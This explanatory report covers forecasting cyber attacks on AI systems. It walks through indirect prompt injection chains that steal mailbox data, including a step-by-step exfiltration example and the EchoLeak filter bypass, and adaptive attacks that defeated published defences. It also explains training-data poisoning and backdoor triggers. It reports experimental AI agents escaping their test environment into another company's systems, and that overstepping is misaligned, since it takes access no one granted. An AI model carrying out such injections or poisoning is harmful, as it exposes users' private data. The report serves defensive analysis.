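# Forecasting cyber attacks on AI systems, and how governments prepare for them

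## AI systems as targets, and what it means to forecast an attack

Cyber attacks on AI systems are attempts to make them misbehave, to steal them or the data they handle, or to use them as a way into other computers. An AI system includes a model, which has learned from data, as well as the data, software, hardware and access controls around the model and the tools it can operate. For years, researchers carried out most of the known attacks to show that they were possible. The stakes have risen as AI has moved into ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI and its risks, puts the share of US workers who use general-purpose AI at 30% in December 2024 and 46% by mid-2025. Governments have to pay for defences before they know which attacks will come, so officials and researchers have begun trying to forecast them.

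A threat actor is a person, group or state that attacks or may attack a system. Since 2026 the term has also had to cover AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, configuration or design that an attacker can use, and one that has no fix yet is called a zero-day. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to get into it or influence it.

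### Where an office assistant is open to attack

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) divides the attack surface of AI systems into five parts: models, data, software, run-time environment and hardware. An office assistant that reads its user's email, drafts replies and can send them has all five. Its model probably came from a supplier or a public repository, where someone could have tampered with it. Its data include the training examples and every email and document it reads at work. Its software relies on programming libraries written by others. The run-time environment is the layer that lets a model run on a particular machine. Engineers often round a model's numbers to fit it onto cheaper hardware, and researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model so that the rounding triggers harmful behaviour. At the hardware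 level, someone with physical access to a graphics processor can copy an entire model from the unencrypted traffic between the processor and the rest of the computer.

An attacker can reach these parts at different moments in the assistant's life. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University for the British government, follows an AI system through design, development, deployment and maintenance. Applied to the assistant, the study's list comes out roughly like this:

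| Stage | What happens to the assistant | Openings for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection (design) | Its makers gather and label sample emails | False labels, planted training examples (data poisoning), weak passwords on the data store |
| Training (development) | They adapt a model with the help of outside code | Tampered components from suppliers, loose control over who can change the model |
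| Release (deployment) | A company connects it to its mailboxes through a cloud service | Unprotected interfaces, cloud settings that let strangers in, copying of the model |
| Use (maintenance) | Staff rely on it daily and the makers update it | Late security fixes, thin logs, employees who abuse their access |

An incoming email can contain text that makes the assistant follow the sender's instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. This attack doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It happens while the assistant is in use, but the study lists the weakness under development, presumably because the makers could still have guarded against it then.

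The researchers also labeled each vulnerability by origin. They attributed it to AI if it exists only because a system contains AI, to software if it would exist anyway, and in some cases to both. Of the 32 entries in their tables, 11 are labeled AI only, 6 software only and 15 both, so about two thirds are at least partly conventional computer security problems. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, dishonest insiders are labeled AI only, though banks face them too. The researchers also chose not to rank the entries, so the tally measures variety and is a poor guide to danger.

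*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers exploit the weakest point in a system, whether it is in the AI or in the software around it. Smith and Ingram add that attackers capable of a conventional break-in often find it more practical than the mathematical tricks that fill the academic literature on fooling models. For example, a company could spend a year teaching an AI email assistant to resist manipulative emails and still have the contents of every mailbox stolen by someone using an administrator's password.

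When the target contains AI, attackers may have different aims, and flaws can be harder to repair. Traditional intruders sought access, higher privileges and data to steal, whereas Smith and Ingram describe attackers who target the model's output by slowing it down, making it less accurate, or overwhelming its operators with false alarms. An intruder might leave the office assistant running and only want it to rate fraudulent invoices as genuine. Programmers can fix most software vulnerabilities with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, which slightly altered pictures still fool after more than a decade of research. Conventional computing has a few such cases too, including Spectre, a family of processor flaws. Engineers responded to Spectre by adding other safeguards around the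 flaw, and Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. For the assistant, this could mean a rule, outside the model's control, that a person must approve any email to a new address.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and agents without authority

Public discussion of "AI cyber attacks" tends to conflate three things. In an attack on an AI system, the AI is the target. For example, someone plants instructions in an email that cause an AI office assistant to forward confidential contracts. In an attack with AI, a person uses AI as a tool, and the target may be a system with no AI in it, such as a hospital's payroll system. In the third case, an AI agent acts without authority, and no human attacker has chosen the target. The agent's operators gave it a task, and it broke into a system that nobody had permitted it to access.

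Each kind of attack calls for a different defence. When an AI assistant is the target, the company that runs it has to secure it. When attackers use AI, everyone with a computer has to install fixes faster. Model providers can also block the accounts of known criminals, but this fails once the criminals run a freely downloadable model on their own machines. Agents that act without authority are primarily a containment problem for the developers who run them. Sinha and colleagues observed that in this case the software itself is the adversary, and that the closest parallel in existing security practice is the disloyal insider. In 2025 they judged that such systems appeared to pose very little risk for the time being. In July 2026 experimental agents from OpenAI got out of their testing environment and into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

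All three grow as AI spreads, and each makes the others worse. The simplest reason for the growth is that there are more targets. In Business Standard's *Security will become a prerequisite for scaling AI*, the head of the security vendor Indusface said his firm had tracked 3,227 zero-days between January and June, and that the share aimed at AI applications had tripled in that time. These are a vendor's own figures and deserve some caution, but an increase is what one would expect.

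AI systems' connections matter more than their numbers, though. An assistant that could only summarise text would be of little use to an attacker. One that can send email lets the attacker send messages from a trusted address, and other people and programs act on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more serious example, in which an attacker who compromises an AI system that helps to guard an organisation's network may leave the whole organisation open to other attacks.

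Attacks have also become easier to carry out. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing security that criminals had used since at least August. The bureau warned that it lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against many targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Three days later, the Google Threat Intelligence Group released its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), with findings from the third quarter of the year. Google's analysts had found groups that manipulate AI coding assistants into adding malicious software to the programs they help to write, as Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reported. Attacking one AI system is then a first step toward attacking everyone who installs the program. AI agents acting without authorization exploit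 the same security lapses as criminals. OpenAI said its agents got into Hugging Face through exposed credentials and software vulnerabilities.

### What researchers expected in 2018

Much of this has a precedent in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which reported the results of a 2017 workshop in Oxford and the research that followed it. Its 26 authors included academics, staff of OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. They considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they acknowledged that one would be hard to tell from human work or simple automation. They expected three changes if nobody developed adequate defences.

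One prediction was that existing threats would expand. AI would take over work that had required skilled people, such as writing fraudulent messages tailored to a single recipient, so more attackers could strike more often and at more targets. This prediction has held up best. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described AI's contribution mainly as speeding up and scaling existing methods. In November John Hultquist, chief analyst at the Google Threat Intelligence Group, similarly said that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a far larger scale.

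They also expected new threats, partly because AI can do things that people cannot and partly because AI systems have weaknesses of their own. They listed data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model misread them, and badly specified goals among these weaknesses. Elsewhere they described attackers who infer a model's parameters by sending it questions, an early version of today's worry about model theft. These forecasts were partly right. Weaknesses peculiar to AI did become a security problem, but they did not list prompt injection, the weakness most relevant to an assistant that reads email. AI has also been slower to produce new kinds of attack than to increase the number of attacks.

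The last expectation was that the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace to its author and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. It is difficult to judge whether this has happened. Google's analysts wrote that current agentic tools "trade stealth for velocity", meaning that they work fast but leave traces in code and network traffic. That seems to contradict the prediction that attacks would be harder to trace, but recognising a tool is much less than identifying the person behind it, and the analysts expect the tools to leave fewer traces in future.

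Brundage and colleagues considered only cases in which a person or an organisation intends harm, and they assigned unintended harm to a separate field, AI safety. Their scheme therefore did not cover agents that break into another company's servers without orders from anyone. In one of their invented scenarios, a criminal gang in eastern Europe uses AI techniques to find new software flaws and spread ransomware to hundreds of millions of devices. Google's analysts reported their first case of attackers who had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in November 2026, more than eight years after the paper and well past its five-year horizon. It would be unfair to call this a miss, because the paper expressly said that the scenarios were not definitive forecasts, but that leaves it unclear what would have counted as a miss.

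### An event, a date and a probability

A forecast that people can plan with, and later check, needs a specific event, a date and a probability. "Attacks will become harder to attribute" describes a vague event and gives no date or probability. A usable forecast, invented here as an example, would be "There is a 40% probability that by 31 December 2027 a government agency in Britain or the United States will publicly confirm that attackers stole data from at least ten organisations through AI assistants with access to email." People with very different views could agree on 1 January 2028 whether this had happened.

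Stating forecasts as probabilities makes it possible to check a forecaster's accuracy. A single forecast of 40% can hardly be proved wrong, whatever happens, but a hundred of them can be checked together. If about forty of the events occur, the forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated. Planners can also use a probability to work out how much a precaution is worth. Words such as "likely" serve neither purpose unless everyone interprets them the same way, so British intelligence analysts tie such phrases to percentage ranges on a scale called the probability yardstick.

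The 2018 paper cited a survey of people who attended Black Hat, a large security conference, in which 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within the next 12 months. This looks like a forecast, but 62% is only the share of people who said yes, and it would be the same whether each of them was barely persuaded or quite certain. Nobody could have checked the prediction a year later either, because hardly anyone could tell AI from ordinary automation by looking at an attack.

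### Why attacks are harder to forecast than weather

People who forecast cyber attacks lack the advantages that weather forecasters have. Weather forecasters learn quickly because they issue a forecast every day and find out the next day how good it was. They also have more than a century of measurements, and their forecasts don't affect the weather.

Attackers adapt to the defence. Brundage and colleagues described how attackers buy commercial antivirus software and study each update to learn what it still misses. They could also submit variants of a malicious program to a public service that runs more than 60 security tools, and keep whichever variant got through. By 2026, attackers' AI systems were comparing a program's code before and after a security fix, inferring the flaw from the difference, and building an attack within hours, before most users had installed the fix. Forecasts based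 on last year's attacks can therefore go out of date, because attackers read the same reports as defenders. Their basic methods change slowly, however. Stolen passwords and outdated software were still the usual way in during 2026, so the general route of an attack is much easier to predict than its timing or its victim.

Secrecy makes attacks harder to forecast. A thief who copies a model or a mailbox leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, especially if logs are thin, which the British researchers listed as a common failing. People who do know about an attack may keep quiet, and Brundage and colleagues noted that even someone with good evidence of who was responsible may withhold it to protect a source or method. This makes incident counts less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI assistance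 or merely from better detection. Secrecy also skews what experts believe about attackers. If the known AI tools are noisy, that may be partly because noisy tools are easier to catch. In practice, a forecaster often has to predict the public report of an attack rather than the attack itself, and the report can come months or years later.

The records are also short. For its 2024 study, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology collected 23 case studies of attacks that involved AI weaknesses, the earliest from 2016. Researchers and professional testers carried out all but about five of them. Two of those five were frauds against face recognition. A man in California wore wigs to match forged identity documents and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits, and two people in China got past a tax office's checks and took $77 million. The researchers named the scarcity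 of real cases as a limitation and tried to compensate with interviews, but only 7 of the 17 organisations they invited took part, and only one of those had deployed its own AI system. None of the client organisations had a plan for a security incident involving AI. Nobody can derive a yearly rate of attacks on office assistants from these records, most of which predate assistants that can send email.

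The last difficulty would remain even with perfect records, because a warning about an attack can lead people to prevent it. Suppose the security team tells the company that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant send contracts to a stranger, and puts the chance at 30% within a year. The company introduces the approval rule, and no theft occurs that year. The rule may have worked, or no one may have tried, in which case it annoyed staff for no benefit. The forecast alone can't show which, so the finance director who wants to scrap the rule has as much evidence as the team that wants to keep it.

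One way round this is to make the forecast conditional, as the 2018 authors did when they described what would follow without adequate defences. The security team could give one probability of an attack in the coming year with the approval rule and another without it. This is more useful to whoever has to decide, because the difference between the two numbers is the estimated effect of the rule. It is also harder to check, because the company will either have the rule that year or not, and only the forecast for what it chose can be compared with what happened. Comparing many companies with and without the rule would partly solve this, provided that they report what happened to them.

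## Prompt injection from the first warnings to 2026

The office assistant's approval rule guards against prompt injection, which can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the AI system, usually to get past its maker's restrictions. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or file and waits for someone else's AI system to read them. Indirect injection is the main danger to an office assistant, because anyone who knows an employee's email address can send the assistant text.

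### How an email becomes an instruction

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. When an assistant summarises an email, the software around the model joins the makers' instructions, the user's request and the text of the email into one prompt. The software can label each part, but the labels are also tokens in the same sequence. Training makes a model more likely to follow its makers' instructions than instructions in an email, but nothing guarantees that it will.

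In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in his CV asking for an interview, and the model may act on it as though the recruiter had written it.

Greater capability doesn't by itself protect a model from prompt injection, because acting on emails is part of an assistant's job. A manager's email asking for the March sales figures is both information and a request that the user probably wants fulfilled. Whether the assistant should comply depends on who really sent the email and what the user would want, and the model can't reliably determine either from the text.

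An attacker who wants a confidential contract could proceed like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business but includes a passage meant for the assistant.
2. Some days later the employee asks the assistant to summarise recent mail about a project.
3. The software fetches the relevant messages, including the attacker's, and adds them to the prompt.
4. The model treats the passage as part of its task and calls a tool to search the mailbox for the contract.
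5. The software runs the search, because the assistant has permission to search, and adds the contract to the prompt.
6. The model sends the text out, either in an email or inside a web address that the attacker controls.
7. The employee receives a normal summary that doesn't mention any of this.

Ordinary access controls don't stop the theft, since the assistant has permission for every action it takes. The attacker needs the assistant to read outsiders' text, have access to something private, and have some way of sending it out. The approval rule blocks the email in step six, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from sending the data out through a web address.

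### What researchers demonstrated in 2023

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection as a threat in *Not what you've signed up for*, months after ChatGPT's release. Before comparable products existed, they built mock applications on OpenAI's models and gave them tools to search the web, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. In one test, a malicious email made the model look through the user's address book and forward the email to other people, whose assistants might then do the same. In another, the model saved the injected instructions in its notes and followed them again in a later session, when the user asked it to read the notes back.

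Greshake and colleagues also tested real products. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, followed instructions hidden in the user's open web page and tried to persuade the user to reveal their real name, so that it could pass the name on through a link. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, worked less well and were much less effective inside larger programs. They said that the attacks were easy to write and often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes.

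The experiments showed that the attacks were possible, but the researchers didn't measure how often they succeeded, which they considered difficult in open-ended conversations. The mock applications handled only content prepared for the tests. The researchers had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, or to the plugins that connected ChatGPT to other services.

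Their expectations went well beyond the tests. They described attacks on personal assistants that read email, look up private data and send it out, the theft outlined above. They thought that greater autonomy would increase the danger, that attackers would hide instructions in images, and that the low skill required would attract people with a financial motive. They found it "hard to imagine a foolproof solution". One difficulty was that a filter might have to be a simpler model to avoid obeying the injected text itself, but a simpler model might miss disguised instructions. They gave no dates or probabilities.

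### EchoLeak

In February 2024, someone found a flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a malicious email made the assistant collect sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user still had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to take data from the same product without the user clicking anything. They named the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructed how it worked. The attacker emailed an employee instructions for Copilot, worded as a request to the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that brought up the email, Copilot put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server. The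 attack got past a filter for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a rule that images could load only from approved sites.

Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June 2025. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no case of its use against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection used to take data from an AI system in commercial use, but the 2024 flaw had already come close, requiring only one click from the user. Both cases were demonstrations by researchers.

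A similar flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. No public evidence of victims emerged either, but a victim would have had trouble noticing because the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers. An employer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing unusual.

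### Attacks on agents in 2026

By 2026 many people had given agents the access that these attacks require. In a survey by the security company Menlo, 36% of consumers had let agents into their email and 20% into their financial accounts, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. The same article describes how researchers at Salt Labs attacked Manus, an agent that can work with a user's Gmail account. Their first email failed, but they noticed that Manus had begun to follow the email's instructions before a safeguard stopped it. They disguised the next email with an unusual encoding, and Manus ran the code hidden in it before warning the user. Manus's makers have since fixed the flaw.

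Check Point Research found that ChatGPT agents working for different customers could leave data for one another in a shared internal service. An attacker could leave instructions there, get a victim's agent to read them, and collect the results from the same place. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* described a demonstration in which the victim's agent handed over Gmail data while answering an ordinary question. The attack depended on both poor separation between customers, which is a conventional security flaw, and a model that followed instructions in what it read. OpenAI has blocked this method.

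*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. One of the attacks poisoned an agent's memory, much as Greshake and colleagues had done with their mock application.

Criminals also showed signs of interest that summer. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. These websites and tools are evidence of intent, but we can't infer from them how many agents have paid.

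### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks, which shows little about how it would perform against an attacker who studies it first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with automated methods that repeatedly propose an attack, score the result and revise the attack. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

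Some of the defences were meant to stop users from extracting forbidden content. The results for defences against prompt injection included these:

| Approach | Examples | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Train the model on examples of attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
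| Have a separate model screen the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| The same, with a different screening model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Run the task again without the user's request and look for suspicious repeated actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of these defences had looked excellent against known attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

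These percentages don't predict how often a criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in the tests of screening models the automated attacker could see how suspicious each attempt had looked. The tests also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best. Nasr and colleagues still consider screening useful against unsophisticated attacks, but their results show that a low success rate for old attacks isn't evidence that a defence will hold against new ones.

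### Success rates for recent models

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with government institutes and AI developers to test how well recent models resist indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all of the 41 scenarios, keep its final answer from revealing it. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

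The participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker usually wouldn't, but they couldn't adapt their attack over several exchanges. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and has since opened a larger contest against agents as companies deploy them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

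Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On a Gray Swan benchmark, a single prompt injection attempt against the model succeeded 0.2% of the time. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison.

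Attack success rates also depend heavily on the test. On the same benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5, with an attack success rate of 5.9% at 15 attempts. In another evaluation, which Anthropic ran with the safeguards outside the model switched off, Sonnet 5 did better, at 0.93% compared with 3.70% for Opus 5. A company that relied on only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong model.

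In the best result so far, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is real progress, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that estimate assumes the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, and attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

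### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who fails can send another email. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.2% per attempt, an attacker would need about 350 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success.

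Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula tends to overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. In a Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder than others, and an attacker who has failed many times is likely facing a hard one.

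The average number of victims doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. At a success rate of 0.2%, one email to each of 10,000 assistants would compromise 20 of them on average. A real mass mailing would probably compromise fewer, because the sender couldn't tailor the text to each mailbox as the testers did, and thousands of similar emails are easier to detect.

The environment an AI assistant works in can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

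### Limiting what a fooled assistant can do

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that developers should assume a model can be fooled and should limit the damage this can cause. He wrote his article because he saw many security professionals mistaking prompt injection for a new version of SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type SQL that makes the database reveal or change its records.

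SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query. The programmer defines the command in advance and leaves a slot for the visitor's text, which the database never interprets as a command. A language model has no such slot, because it processes instructions and data in the same way. Training a model to prefer its makers' instructions, or marking the untrusted text, lowers the risk but does not create a boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks it is very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. OpenAI made a similar admission the same month, according to The Decoder.

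He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". His argument applies to current models but not to a future design that processed instructions separately from data.

He recommends that an assistant lose privileges while it handles a stranger's text, keeping only those its user would give the stranger. It could then summarise an unknown sender's email but not search the mailbox on the sender's behalf. He also recommends logging what the assistant does, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones may give a warning. He suggests that a language model may not be suitable for uses where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

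CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, goes further by having a model write the whole plan as a short program before the model sees any untrusted text. If the user asks for a summary of today's mail, the program fetches the messages, summarises them and displays the result. An instruction in one of the emails can still distort the summary, but it can't add a step that sends a contract to a stranger. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke worked like this, so their results aren't evidence against CaMeL.

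The design makes an assistant less flexible. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents working together and measures how useful they remain on two sets of tasks. To make the agents reasonably useful, the researchers had to add a precise description of every tool's output, because the model has to write its plan before it sees any results. An ordinary agent can look at a result and then decide what to do next. The researchers consider writing the descriptions a modest, one-time job, which seems right for a company with a fixed set of tools. It would be harder for an assistant that must use unfamiliar tools. The design also doesn't suit a request such as "do whatever Anna's email asks", because the model would have to write its plan before reading the email.

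Simpler restrictions also have drawbacks. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly let organisations stop Copilot from using outside emails in some situations. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot may then miss relevant information, and for a sales team that would include much of what its customers write.

### What the early warning left open

Greshake and colleagues predicted in considerable detail how these attacks would work, from the email that an assistant reads to the link that sends data out. A company that took their predictions seriously in 2023 would have had good reason to adopt something like the approval rule and to restrict links.

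A government could not have learned from the first warnings when to expect an attack. Researchers found the first prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot about a year later, and the first that needed no click after about two years. Reports of criminals building tools came after more than three years. The paper mentioned Copilot, Bing Chat, Google's Bard and ChatGPT's plugins, but did not predict which would prove vulnerable first.

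They also did not predict the scale of the attacks. They wrote that such attacks could affect millions of users, but Reddy and Gujral knew of no confirmed breach before EchoLeak, and EchoLeak had no known victims. Perhaps criminals had easier methods, such as stolen passwords, or researchers found the worst flaws first. Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed.

David C warns, without giving a date, that a wave of breaches may follow if developers build language models into most applications without designing for prompt injection. He bases this on SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s and which peaked around 2010. Prompt injection was not named until 2022.

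## Poisoned training data and compromised AI software

Prompt injection targets an assistant that is already in use, but attackers can also tamper earlier with what developers use to build it. They can plant examples in the training data, which is called data poisoning, or compromise the software supply chain, meaning the outside code, packages, models and services the assistant depends on. Researchers had published hundreds of papers on data poisoning by 2023, but criminals have mostly attacked the software.

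### How planted examples create a backdoor

During training, a language model predicts the next token in a text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more probable. If a few hundred documents contain an odd phrase that is always followed by nonsense, the model learns to produce nonsense after that phrase. Because the phrase hardly occurs anywhere else, the rest of the data does little to correct this behaviour. Researchers call such a phrase a trigger, and hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger is called a backdoor.

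In an office assistant, the trigger could be a made-up supplier number that makes the assistant rate any invoice with that number as genuine. Testers who didn't know the number would see the assistant check invoices properly.

### What it costs to poison a public dataset

Most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could do this in practice and how much it would cost.

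Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone training on one has to download the images, sometimes years after its makers compiled the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can choose what images later users download from it. An attacker spending $60 a year could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. Researchers testing this risk bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

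The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In another test, replacing the same number of images made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time. These images would have cost more each, up to $1,000 in total, because an attacker can't change the captions and has to find images whose captions suit the attack.

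Wikipedia was vulnerable in a different way, through the snapshots it takes twice a month, which many AI developers train on. The snapshot software goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before its turn. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but the snapshot would keep the edit even if someone removed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves and acknowledged that blocked accounts and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

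Six of the image datasets now include digital fingerprints of their images, so downloaders can reject any file that has changed. This stops the attack but also rejects files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched their originals. Three datasets published after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints.

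### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples even as the training dataset grows. Earlier studies of language models had mostly assumed that an attacker needs a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

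Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then a long string of gibberish. After training, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They measured the perplexity of the model's continuations, which is high when the tokens are hard to predict, as in gibberish. Text was visibly damaged when the trigger raised perplexity by 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and the models wrote normally without the trigger.

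The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of a dataset of *D* tokens is 420,000 / *D*, which halves whenever the dataset doubles. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data, the share Zhang and colleagues used in an earlier study, the number of documents needed would double with the dataset. The table compares these two cases, using the newer study's average of 1,680 tokens per document and its main setting of 20 training tokens per parameter.

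| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about 6 million documents, while 250 documents would be only 0.0000042%. The experiment doesn't show whether 250 would still be enough at that scale, because its largest model was far smaller.

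Writing 250 documents takes the same effort however large the dataset is, but the attacker also has to get them into it. If a developer's filters kept only one in twenty of the attacker's pages, the attacker would have to publish 5,000 to get 250 included. Anthropic argues that inclusion was always the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

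Other tests by Souly and colleagues suggest that the result isn't limited to gibberish. They planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. They also poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, so that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

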